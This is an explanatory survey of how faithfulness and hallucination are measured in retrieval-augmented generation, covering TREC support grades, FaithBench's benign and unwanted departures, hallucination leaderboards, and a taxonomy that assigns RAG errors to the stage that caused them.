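The sentence "A 2019 trial of 420 adults in Spain shows that Lumerol prevents migraines" has all three faults but would still be partly supported, because the year, the drug and the adult patients are right. It would score 0.5, the same as a sentence with one fault.

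The "partial support" grade fits an added detail best, since a reader can delete "in Spain" and keep the rest. A dropped hedge is harder to separate from its claim. If the whole sentence were "Lumerol prevents migraines", one assessor might choose "full support" because it is close enough, another might choose "partial support" because the passage links the drug to prevention, and a third might choose "no support" because the passage's claim is weaker.

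Researchers also disagree about how much credit partial support deserves. If an answer consisted of the four sentences in the table, its score would range from 0.25 to 1:

| Rule | Credit for partial support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1.00 |

RAGBench, a 2024 benchmark for RAG systems, follows the strict rule and counts every partly supported sentence as hallucinated. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests automatically written surveys of scientific papers, follows the lenient rule. Its LLM judge chooses among three grades, but the reported share of supported claims combines "fully" and "partially". Partial support includes claims that overstate the cited paper, so a survey that repeatedly drops the hedges in its sources could still score 100%.

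TREC's approach has precedents in audits of generative search engines, which answer a query in prose with links to web pages. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had crowd workers check the citations of several commercial engines, and they too kept partial support as a separate grade. Keeping it separate lets other researchers choose how to count partial support, which they can't do once a dataset has merged the grades.

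The strict rule penalizes long sentences, because one wrong word removes all credit for the sentence. Weighted scores are less sensitive to this. If a writer splits a half-supported sentence into a supported one and an unsupported one, the weighted average stays at 0.5, while the strict score rises from 0 to 0.5. But a weighted score of 0.5 can mean either that half the sentences are fully supported and the rest have no support, or that every sentence is only partly supported.

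### Where assessors and GPT-4o disagreed

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the assessors' grades with GPT-4o's for 45 submissions and 36 questions. For 22 of the questions (6,742 pairs), the assessors graded without seeing GPT-4o's grade. For the other 14 (4,165 pairs), they saw it and could correct it.

When the assessors worked from scratch, their grades matched GPT-4o's for 56% of pairs. The table gives every combination of grades as a percentage of all pairs.

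| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: no support** | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 |

GPT-4o and the assessors differed by one grade on 36.6% of pairs and by two grades (full versus no support) on 7.4%. "Partial" was GPT-4o's least reliable grade. Assessors agreed with 76% of its "no support" grades and 66% of its "full" grades, but with only 33% of its "partial" grades. For pairs that GPT-4o graded "partial", the assessors chose "no support" more often than "partial".

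Agreement between assessors and GPT-4o is modest after correcting for chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. Merging partial support with no support raises kappa to 0.47, but merging it with full support raises it only to 0.37, because assessors and GPT-4o often disagreed about whether a passage gave any support.

The choice of rule also changes how generous GPT-4o appears. The published counts give these averages over all the pairs that assessors graded from scratch:

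| | Assessors | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Weighted | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Lenient | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade, exact agreement rose to 72%. Disagreements between neighbouring grades fell to 20.4%, while those between full and no support stayed about the same, at 7.6%. The two conditions used different questions, which may explain part of the rise. Assessors may also have deferred to the model in doubtful cases and overridden it mainly when they thought it was plainly wrong.

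GPT-4o was much better at ranking systems than at grading single answers. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For weighted precision in the from-scratch condition, tau was 0.88 for whole submissions, so GPT-4o and the assessors put roughly 94% of pairs of submissions in the same order. For individual answers, tau was 0.47, or about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A developer could therefore use such a judge to choose between two systems with clearly different scores, but should be cautious about using it to decide whether a particular answer is safe to show.

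### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues asked another person to grade 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch.

| Share of disputed pairs (%) | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| New judge agreed with GPT-4o | 51 | 52 |
| New judge agreed with the assessor | 31 | 37 |
| New judge agreed with neither | 18 | 11 |

The second column covers cases in which the assessors had seen GPT-4o's grade and overruled it. Even in these cases, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors.

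Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The follow-up gives only limited support for this, because it relied on one person, who still rejected GPT-4o's grade in about half the disputed cases. It gives stronger evidence that a single assessor's grade is an unreliable standard for testing a model. The judges also favoured different grades. In the disputed cases, NIST's assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time and the follow-up judge chose "full support" 50% of the time, while GPT-4o and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, each chose "partial support" about half the time. Llama agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, but this doesn't show that the two models were right.

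*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the longer paper on the same study, gives examples of clear mistakes. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence about Swift and an early boyfriend both being 19, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes appeared to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence, or chose "partial" only because the passage was on a similar theme.

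Other cases are debatable even after review. One answer stated that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. GPT-4o chose "partial", which the researchers list as a mistake because they consider the sentence fully supported. But the published excerpt reports this about only one relationship, so "partial" seems a reasonable grade. The answer generalizes slightly beyond its source, and RAGTruth's first annotators often left unsupported generalizations like this unmarked.

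### Changes in 2025 and 2026

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 track kept the three grades, the weights and the rule about the first citation. The questions became longer, with two or three sentences covering several topics, and answers could have up to 400 words. The open model GPT-OSS 120B replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge. Assessors graded citations for only 17 of the 105 questions. The new judge ranked systems much as the assessors did but gave them higher scores. For example, it gave the best-supported submission a precision of 0.95, while the assessors gave it 0.84.

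That submission shows why support alone is a poor measure of quality. A system can earn a high support score by staying close to its passages and leaving out most of what the reader asked about. TREC separately checks how many "nuggets", the key facts a good answer needs, appear in each answer. In the fully manual assessment, the best-supported submission covered only 6% of the essential nuggets, the lowest of the 20 submissions assessed this way. The submission with the best coverage, 39%, had a support precision of only 0.36.

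For nuggets, the 2025 track used the strict rule, so an answer that only partly covered a fact got no credit for it. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports that the official 2026 results use the same rule, with GPT-6.1 Sol assigning the grades. In the support score, "partial" means that a sentence contains something its passage lacks, but in the nugget score it means that the answer leaves out part of the nugget.

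In 2026, every system had to find its own passages, because the organizers dropped the task in which they supplied them. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), by one of the participating teams, describes 119 questions and a limit of 1,024 words per answer. Citation support remained one of three goals, alongside nugget coverage and a direct comparison of answers. The team noticed that the scoring gives systems an incentive to delete bad citations, because doing so can raise precision without lowering recall, even though the answer's wording stays the same. However, a sentence that loses its last citation scores zero for recall.

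The 2025 data that NIST published for one submission to RAGTIME, a related track on reports drawn from news in several languages, record support only as true or false rather than in three grades. For 2026, NIST's *Call for Participation* announced AutoJudge, a track that ranks LLM judges by how closely they match the official human assessments.

### What a degree adds to a category

A specific error label does not always show how much of a sentence is supported. In MEMERAG, "added information" could describe both the Lumerol sentence with "in Spain" and a sentence the model made up entirely. TREC would grade the first "partial support" and the second "no support", so an operator could make a small correction to the first and delete the second.

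A support grade does not show how to correct a sentence. The three faulty Lumerol sentences get the same grade, but an editor would have to delete the country from one, restore "may" in another and look up the number of patients for the third. To find each fault, the editor has to reread the passage, which the assessor has already done. A developer who sees the share of partly supported sentences rise after an update also can't tell which of these faults has become more common.

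*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tests LLM judges with both kinds of instruction. One judge chooses among full support, partial support, no support, contradicted and irrelevant. The other works out the strongest claim that the passage justifies. If the sentence goes beyond that claim, the judge labels the main gap as relation, modality (such as a dropped "may"), scope, time or number, and records how severe it is. For the dropped hedge, it could output "modality" and a corrected claim, "Lumerol may prevent migraines", which an editor could use directly. But because it names only the main gap, it would leave two faults unnamed in a sentence with a dropped hedge, a wrong number and an invented country.

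## FaithBench: harmful and harmless departures

TREC's grades record how much of a sentence a passage supports, but not whether a reader would object to the unsupported part. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to separate departures a reader would accept from those a reader would not want. They labelled 750 summaries that ten models had written of 75 passages. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and a program for detecting departures.

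### Questionable, benign and unwanted

Annotators marked every span that departed from the passage, or might do so, and labelled it. The examples are FaithBench's own, lightly reworded.

| Label | Definition | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Not clearly a departure; people may disagree | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Clearly a departure, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader finds it acceptable or welcome | Tesla's Model S sells for $79k | Tesla makes the Model S |
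| Unwanted, intrinsic | The passage contradicts it, at least in part | I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | The passage neither supports nor implies it, and it is not factual | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |

FaithBench's "unwanted" category covers several faults that TofuEval separates. In one example, the model says koi weigh one pound, although the passage gives that weight for goldfish. In another, it changes "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat". The "extrinsic" label doesn't cover all added information, because true additions usually count as benign. Annotators therefore have to judge whether an addition is true as well as whether the passage supports it.

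The definitions don't settle how to label a summary that corrects its source. If a passage states that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless, the summary contradicts the passage, but world knowledge supports it. Bao and colleagues use this example to show that a true statement can be unfaithful, but they don't say whether it is "benign" or "intrinsic". Many readers would welcome the correction, but it would mislead someone who is checking the passage for errors.

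### Passages on which detectors disagreed

The passages come from a leaderboard on which Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries depart from the source. Some are meant to trick models by combining facts about unrelated people or things. One mentions "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o's summary put Disclosure's song on Taylor's album.

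To find hard cases, the researchers ran five automatic detectors on the ten models' summaries. They kept 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They later removed passages that contradicted themselves or contained stray captions and advertisements. The annotators also had trouble judging some sports passages because they did not know enough European sports terminology.

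FaithBench's rates are therefore much higher than a random sample would give. In the datasets that Huang and Lane combined, annotators marked an average of 15.4% of the words in FaithBench's summaries, compared with 3.0% in RAGTruth's news summaries. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, which may explain part of this gap.

### Agreement on the labels

Eleven annotators took part, most of them specialists in detecting such errors. At least two judged each summary, first alone and then in discussion, though they could keep a label if they were confident in it. The researchers then scored each summary separately for each annotator, using the worst label that annotator had given to any of its spans. From best to worst, the labels were consistent (no departure), benign, questionable and unwanted. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa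 does.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent / benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues describe annotator agreement on "benign" and "questionable" as low but give no separate figures for them. The low agreement on "questionable" follows partly from its definition, since an annotator who chooses it expects other people to see the case differently.

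Agreement between annotators was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and the discussions raised it considerably. The published figures were probably calculated after the discussions. If so, they overstate how often two people working alone would agree that a departure is harmless.

### Results for the ten models

The table converts the published percentages into counts. Each model wrote 75 summaries, and each summary has the most severe label that any annotator gave it.

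| | Consistent | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29 | 6 | 7 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 13 | 16 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 23 | 4 | 6 | 42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 15 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| Command-R | 6 | 6 | 12 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 5 | 6 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 5 | 4 | 55 |
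| **All** | **175** | **74** | **77** | **424** |

Which model looks better depends on whether the labels separate harmful departures from harmless ones. Gemini-1.5-Flash produced 23 summaries without any departure and Claude-3.5-Sonnet only 13, so a yes-or-no label for departures would favour Gemini. But Claude had fewer summaries with unwanted departures, 36 against Gemini's 42, because many of its other departures were benign.

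A single strict annotator can determine a label in this table. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead used the most severe label that a majority of annotators supported. This lowered the number of unwanted summaries from 424 to 396 and raised consistent ones from 175 to 203.

### When a benign departure is a fault

Whether an addition is harmless depends on who reads it and why. According to one passage, 23% of the University of Mississippi's students are minorities and its international students come from 90 nations. A summary of the passage describes the student body as diverse, and FaithBench labels this addition benign. A prospective student might find it helpful, but a researcher comparing universities would need the figures, because "diverse" is a judgment that does not appear in the passage.

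Details added from common knowledge can also be wrong. When a passage mentions President Biden's visit to Japan and the summary adds the first name Joe, FaithBench treats the addition as benign because most people know the name. Adding a first name when summarizing an old article about President Bush in Japan could introduce an error, since both presidents named Bush went there.

The problem is more serious when the documents are the only authority, as with the rules for a free trial. If an answer adds that the trial requires a credit card, an annotator might call the addition benign because trials usually require one, but a company that asks for no card would want it counted as an error.

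A label for such cases is still useful, because an operator can decide later whether to count them. RAGTruth's flag for content that may be true allows this choice, but TofuEval's exemption for common knowledge does not. FaithBench's label also requires that a reader would accept the addition, though annotators can apply this condition loosely. One published example of a benign departure turns "I ate a lot for lunch" into "Overeating causes obesity", which may be true but is unlikely to be what a reader wants from a summary of the original sentence.

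### How well detectors did

Bao and colleagues tested detectors on whether they rejected summaries with unwanted or questionable departures and accepted the rest.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Used to choose the passages |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 | No |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2 | No |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 58.9 | No |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2 | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1 (Vectara) | 55.3 | No |
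| TrueTeacher (Google) | 52.9 | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 52.0 | Yes |

The selection of passages explains some of these poor scores. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two must be wrong, so the detectors used for selection could not all do well. The test is fairer to the other detectors, but the best of those was only 12 points above chance.

RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and checks each one, had the highest score for whole summaries. For single sentences it scored 50.0%, no better than chance. If RAGAS had not explicitly checked a sentence, the researchers counted that sentence as accepted, which probably lowered this score. Still, an editor could not rely on RAGAS to find the faulty sentence in a summary it had rejected.

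### Guiding a judge with human labels

Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench's labels to build a better LLM judge, FaithJudge. Along with the summary it is judging, FaithJudge receives the nine other models' summaries of the same passage, the spans that annotators marked in them, the labels for those spans and the related parts of the source. If an annotator has marked one summary for putting Disclosure's song on Taylor's album, for example, the annotation can help FaithJudge detect the same mistake in another.

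With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for detectors without these examples. Both figures leave out benign and questionable summaries, so neither is comparable with the 62.3% for RAGAS. The full results show how FaithJudge handled the cases in between:

| Majority label | Accepted by FaithJudge | Rejected by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
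| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

In a second test, FaithJudge classified summaries as "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted". It identified only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, labeling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. An operator who wanted to allow harmless additions but block harmful ones could not have relied on FaithJudge to tell them apart. People also disagree about which departures are benign, so some of the 74 misses may be defensible.

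The researchers then extended FaithJudge to question answering, using RAGTruth's questions, passages and annotated answers. FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 85.4% on this task, and they used it to rate newer models.

| Responses that FaithJudge rejected | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 of 72 (25%) | 1 of 139 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 29 of 72 (40%) | 7 of 139 (5%) |
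| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 of 72 (39%) | 13 of 139 (9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 72 (44%) | 17 of 139 (12%) |

The rates for questions may be too high, because Tamber and colleagues left out questions for which RAGTruth's annotators had found no departures in any answer. That probably made the remaining set harder than average. The rates could also be too low, because FaithJudge relies on RAGTruth's original, incomplete labels and may overlook some errors.

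FaithJudge also needs human labels for other responses to the same passages, so it can compare models on a fixed test but can't check a live system's answers to new questions.

### Rates for newer models

Vectara has run its leaderboard since 2023. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a departure. The original test used about 1,000 mostly short articles, and by 2025 the leading models' departure rates had become hard to tell apart. In late 2025, Vectara replaced those articles with 7,731 others of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), from fields such as law, medicine and finance.

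At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with departures from the supplied text in 3.3% of its summaries. Several leading models at the end of 2025 had rates above 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which had a rate of 13.6%. The launch results do not cover models released in 2026.

Google DeepMind and other Google teams run a similar test that includes questions as well as summaries. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) gives models a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. LLM judges first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, because a model could avoid departures by answering evasively. They then check whether the remaining responses are fully grounded in the document. Vectara instead leaves refusals out of the rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarized.

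The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), kept the same requests but replaced the judges. A model's score could therefore differ between versions even if its responses were equally faithful. The request writers were told to avoid requests that needed mathematical or logical reasoning, expert knowledge or an interpretation of the author's intent, so a good score is weak evidence that a model draws valid conclusions from documents.

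### What a single rate leaves out

A rate depends heavily on who or what does the judging. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini:

| Judge | Responses rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 (5.7%) |
| o3-mini | 64 (12.5%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 (18.4%) |

The ranking of models was more stable across judges. All three ranked Llama 4 Maverick below Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, and none ranked itself first. A leaderboard may therefore be more reliable for comparing the faithfulness of two models than for estimating how often either departs from its source.

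A detector's mistakes matter most when departures are rare. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a departure, and a detector rejects 80% of these and 5% of the faithful summaries. The reported rate would be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%, and more than half of the rejected summaries would be faithful.

Departure rates also vary with the length and difficulty of the text. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles. This may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, up to 20% of the article's length, and a single departure fails a summary. In FaithBench, where passages are much shorter, some models had higher rates when the passage was very short, because they added details to fill out the summary. Belikova and Rykov accordingly treat a departure rate as describing a model together with its input, evidence and unit of measurement, rather than the model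 alone.

Neither Vectara's rate nor the FACTS Grounding score separates harmless departures from harmful ones. Vectara's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", so even a sensible inference breaks the rules, and if HHEM detects that inference, it counts as much as a reversed fact. A model like Claude-3.5-Sonnet, with many benign departures, would look worse on such a measure than it would to a general reader. The launch results don't show whether the high rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have a similar cause.

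Vectara also has a commercial interest in these figures. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a program that corrects departures, and high rates for well-known models make both products look more necessary. The leaderboard's articles are private and its detector is a commercial version, so outsiders can't check individual verdicts. FaithBench is easier to trust in this respect because its human labels are public and its results include near-chance scores for Vectara's own detectors.

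## Classifying errors by the stage that caused them

The schemes so far describe how an answer relates to its passages, but a developer repairing the system also needs to know why the answer went wrong. A company's chatbot might invent a rule because the search missed the right document or because the model didn't use it, and the two answers could be identical. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts wrong answers by the stage that caused them. These categories make it clearer what to repair, but causes are hard to identify. An automatic classifier chose the same stage as human annotators in only 58% of cases.

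### Errors before the model writes anything

Leung and colleagues' RAG system has four stages. Chunking cuts each document into short pieces, and retrieval finds eight of them. Reranking then uses a second model to reorder those eight and passes the best five to the generator, Llama 3 8B. Eight of the sixteen error types arise before generation.

| Stage | Type | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
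| Chunking | Overchunking | Pieces are too small to make sense alone | A piece praises a travel firm's new "platform" but omits the sentence that identifies it as an online booking platform |
| Chunking | Underchunking | Pieces mix several topics | Text about a cleaning firm's business risks leads the model to answer an unanswerable question about its financial controls |
| Chunking | Context mismatch | A cut separates linked information | A piece about typhoons mentions "the country" but not the Philippines, so the search misses it |
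| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the needed pieces | A question concerns two companies, but all the top results are about one |
| Retrieval | Low relevance | Results are only loosely related | The search returns many pieces of a report, but none gives its publication year |
| Retrieval | Semantic drift | Results match keywords but not the intent | The results discuss two defendants but omit one defendant's prison term |
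| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed piece | The piece with H. Price's prison term falls below the cut-off |
| Reranking | Low precision | The reranker favours irrelevant pieces | Pieces that mention New York lead the model to name the New York Stock Exchange, although the documents do not say where the company's shares trade |

### Errors in generation

The other eight types are errors by the model that writes the answer.

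| Type | What the model does | Example from an answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention failure | Answers when it should decline | Green Fields raised no funds in December 2018 | The documents do not cover its fundraising that month |
| Fabricated content | Invents something although the documents contain the answer | K. Mendoza has a history of Parkinson's disease | Mendoza was generally healthy before the current symptoms |
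| Parametric overreliance | Relies on knowledge from training instead of the documents | Artistic Creations' liabilities were $85 million | The model used general financial knowledge to calculate a total that the documents do not support |
| Incomplete answer | Omits critical details from a correct answer | A dividend reflected a firm's strong performance, with a net profit of $60 million | The answer does not explain that the dividend showed healthy cash flow |
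| Misinterpretation | Misuses the retrieved content | M. Ward received four years in prison, and Q. Ruiz may appeal | Ruiz received five years, and the model wrongly combined facts about the two defendants |
| Contextual misalignment | Gives true information that does not address the question | M. Harris received a life sentence for homicide | The question asked what Harris did, which was to tamper with a business partner's brakes |
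| Chronological inconsistency | Confuses dates or their order | Green Fields changed its board in December 2021, before JetWing did in October | October comes before December, and JetWing's change was in September |
| Numerical error | Misstates or miscalculates a number | InnovateTech cut its liabilities by $50 million | The cut was $30 million, but the model added two numbers together |

These types overlap, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge. The $85 million answer is also an abstention failure, because the correct response was that the documents do not give the total. "Parametric overreliance" and "fabricated content" can both describe material that is missing from the passages, so an annotator has to guess whether the model learned it in training or fabricated it. "Misinterpretation" is especially broad, covering both wrong reasoning and mis-referencing, which MEMERAG's annotators label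 separately.

### One invented detail with five possible causes

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot what to submit with a parental leave request. The company's policy requires a birth or adoption certificate, but the chatbot answers "a letter from your manager". No document mentions such a letter. Under a scheme like MEMERAG's, annotators would label this as added information whether or not the chatbot had retrieved the sentence about certificates.

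| What happened to the sentence | Type in Leung and colleagues' scheme | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking cut it off from the heading "Parental leave", so the search missed it | Context mismatch | Split documents by section |
| It was in a clear, complete piece, but the search did not return it | Missed retrieval | Reword the question or combine keyword search with vector search |
| The search returned it, but the reranker dropped it | Low recall | Train the reranker on company documents or pass on more pieces |
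| It reached the model, which ignored it | Fabricated content | Check answers against the passages before showing them |
| The collection never contained it | Abstention failure | Train the model to decline |

A developer who knows only that the chatbot adds information might replace the model when the fault is in the search. A contradiction narrows down the cause more, because the model must have received the passage it contradicts. When the policy allows 16 weeks of leave and the chatbot offers 20, the answer is a contradiction if the model received the passage about the 16 weeks, and added information if it didn't.

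In the first three rows of the table, the model also made a mistake, because it should have declined to answer without the policy, but Leung and colleagues assign an error to the earliest faulty stage. Training the model to decline would prevent the false answer, but the employee would not learn about the certificate until someone fixed the earlier stage.

### Faithful answers that are wrong or incomplete

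An answer can also pass a faithfulness check but be incomplete. Leung and colleagues include a question about the prison terms that two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, received. The system answered only that Cooper had received four years. The retrieved passages supported this but did not include Nelson's three-year term. An annotator who saw only the question and the passages could tell that the answer was incomplete, but not that the collection contained the missing fact.

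The answer about M. Harris's life sentence is faithful too, but it answers a different question. MEMERAG's separate relevance label could catch this error, and TREC's check for key facts could catch the missing prison term.

A stage can also fail without making the answer wrong. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that correctly explains what "GDPR" stands for, although the search failed to return the section that defines it. The model knew the term from its training. The same search fault would cause a wrong answer to a question about the company's own procedures, which the model could not know. In tests of five open-source RAG systems, 551 of 1,500 runs had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those runs still gave a correct answer, so checking only final answers would miss their faults.

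### How people and the classifier assigned causes

Leung and colleagues tested their system mainly on DragonBall, a set of questions about artificially generated documents on finance, law and medicine. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and marked 832 of the 3,108 English answers as wrong. The researchers reviewed 406 of these and confirmed 377 as errors. For each error, they chose the earliest faulty stage and then one or more error types within that stage. They annotated the errors themselves because the task required expert knowledge of RAG systems, but they do not report how often two annotators agreed.

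Their automatic classifier, RAGEC, works backwards through the system:

1. If more than half of the pieces needed for the answer reached the model, or if no such pieces exist, it assigns the error to generation.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a needed piece, it assigns the error to reranking.
3. Otherwise, it checks whether the needed pieces contain the concepts in the question. If fewer than 80% of the concepts appear, it assigns the error to chunking, and if not, to retrieval.
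4. GPT-4o mini then chooses an error type within that stage. It does this ten times, and the most frequent choice becomes the label.

The table compares the stages that people and RAGEC chose.

| | RAGEC: chunking | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| People: retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 |
| People: reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
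| People: generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 |

RAGEC and the human annotators agreed on the stage for 218 of the 377 errors (57.8%), a Cohen's kappa of about 0.41. The annotators attributed 284 errors (75%) to stages before generation. RAGEC attributed 122 errors to generation, but the annotators attributed 60 of these to an earlier stage, so a developer who relied on RAGEC might try to improve the model when the search needed fixing.

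Choosing among sixteen error types, RAGEC agreed with human annotators 40.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini agreed with them 31.1% of the time when asked to choose directly among all the types. The researchers selected RAGEC's design because it agreed best with these annotations, so its accuracy on new data could be lower.

The thresholds also affect which stage an error is assigned to. Suppose an answer needs three pieces of evidence and the search finds two. RAGEC would assign the error to generation, because the search found more than half of the evidence. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing RAG systems, requires 70% of the evidence, so it would assign the same error to retrieval.

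### Two errors or one uncertain label

Annotators could choose several error types for one answer, but Leung and colleagues do not report how often this happened. To analyze which types occur together, they instead used RAGEC's labels, counting the most frequent and second most frequent of its ten choices for each answer. A second type appeared for 444 of the 832 wrong answers. Misinterpretation often appeared with fabricated content or contextual misalignment.

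These figures are weak evidence that errors occur together. GPT-4o mini could assign only one type each time, and it assigned the same type all ten times for the other 388 answers. A second type shows only that the assigned type varied. The answer may contain two errors, or one error that fits two definitions.

### How common each cause was

The mix of causes varied greatly between datasets. The table gives RAGEC's labels for both languages of DragonBall and for CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia.

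| Share of wrong answers (%) | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 29 | 15 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 31 | 25 | 22 |
| Reranking | 7 | 31 | 2 |
| Generation | 33 | 29 | 76 |

CLAPnq has no chunking errors because its documents come already divided into self-contained passages. The share of errors from each stage also depends on the model. Joren and colleagues found that smaller models often invented answers or declined to answer even when the context was sufficient, so a stronger model than Llama 3 8B would probably have made fewer generation errors.

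Fabricated content accounted for only 34 of the 832 English DragonBall errors and 87 of the 1,222 CLAPnq errors. Leung and colleagues conclude that invented content is relatively rare and that retrieval and chunking may deserve more attention. But the counts are low partly because the scheme records an error as missed retrieval when the search misses a passage and the model invents something to fill the gap. The number of answers with added information could therefore be much higher.

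### What the researchers fixed

Leung and colleagues then used RAGEC's results to improve their system. Context mismatch was the main chunking error, so they split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths. They also retrieved more pieces and passed more of them to the model to reduce missed retrieval and low recall.

| Wrong answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
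| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| **All** | **832** | **534** |

The share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors became less common in the stages that the researchers had changed, which suggests that the diagnosis was useful even though many individual labels were probably wrong. However, the researchers made the changes together and did not test other fixes, and a developer might have tried the same changes without a classifier.

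Generation errors did not fall, and fabricated content rose from 34 cases to 53. One possible reason is that extra passages make the model's task harder, as *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests. Another possible reason is that, under RAGEC's first rule, more of the remaining errors meet the threshold for being classed as generation errors when the system passes on more pieces.

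*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the right diagnosis helps. Its program chooses a repair according to the cause it identifies, such as a new search if evidence is missing or new reasoning if the evidence is sufficient. The program corrected 22.1% of wrong answers when its diagnosis matched that of a stronger model and 10.5% when it did not. Some of this gap may arise because errors that are hard to diagnose are also hard to repair.

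### Newer attempts to locate the fault

Naveed and colleagues extended Leung and colleagues' error types to cover two more steps, rewriting the question and converting it into a vector. Their program, RAGLog, examines a system's logs without a reference answer. In 252 of the 357 runs with wrong answers (71%), at least one stage before generation was faulty. This is close to the 75% that Leung and colleagues' annotators attributed to stages before generation, although Naveed and colleagues used LLM judges to assign the labels.

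RAGLog identified faulty stages with an F1 of 0.73, higher than the coding agents Claude Code (0.58) and Codex (0.52). RAGLog had learned from examples labelled by the same judges, while the agents were given only written definitions, so part of its lead may come from learning how those judges label. On faults the researchers planted, the scores were much closer, at 0.84 for RAGLog, 0.80 for Claude Code and 0.82 for Codex.

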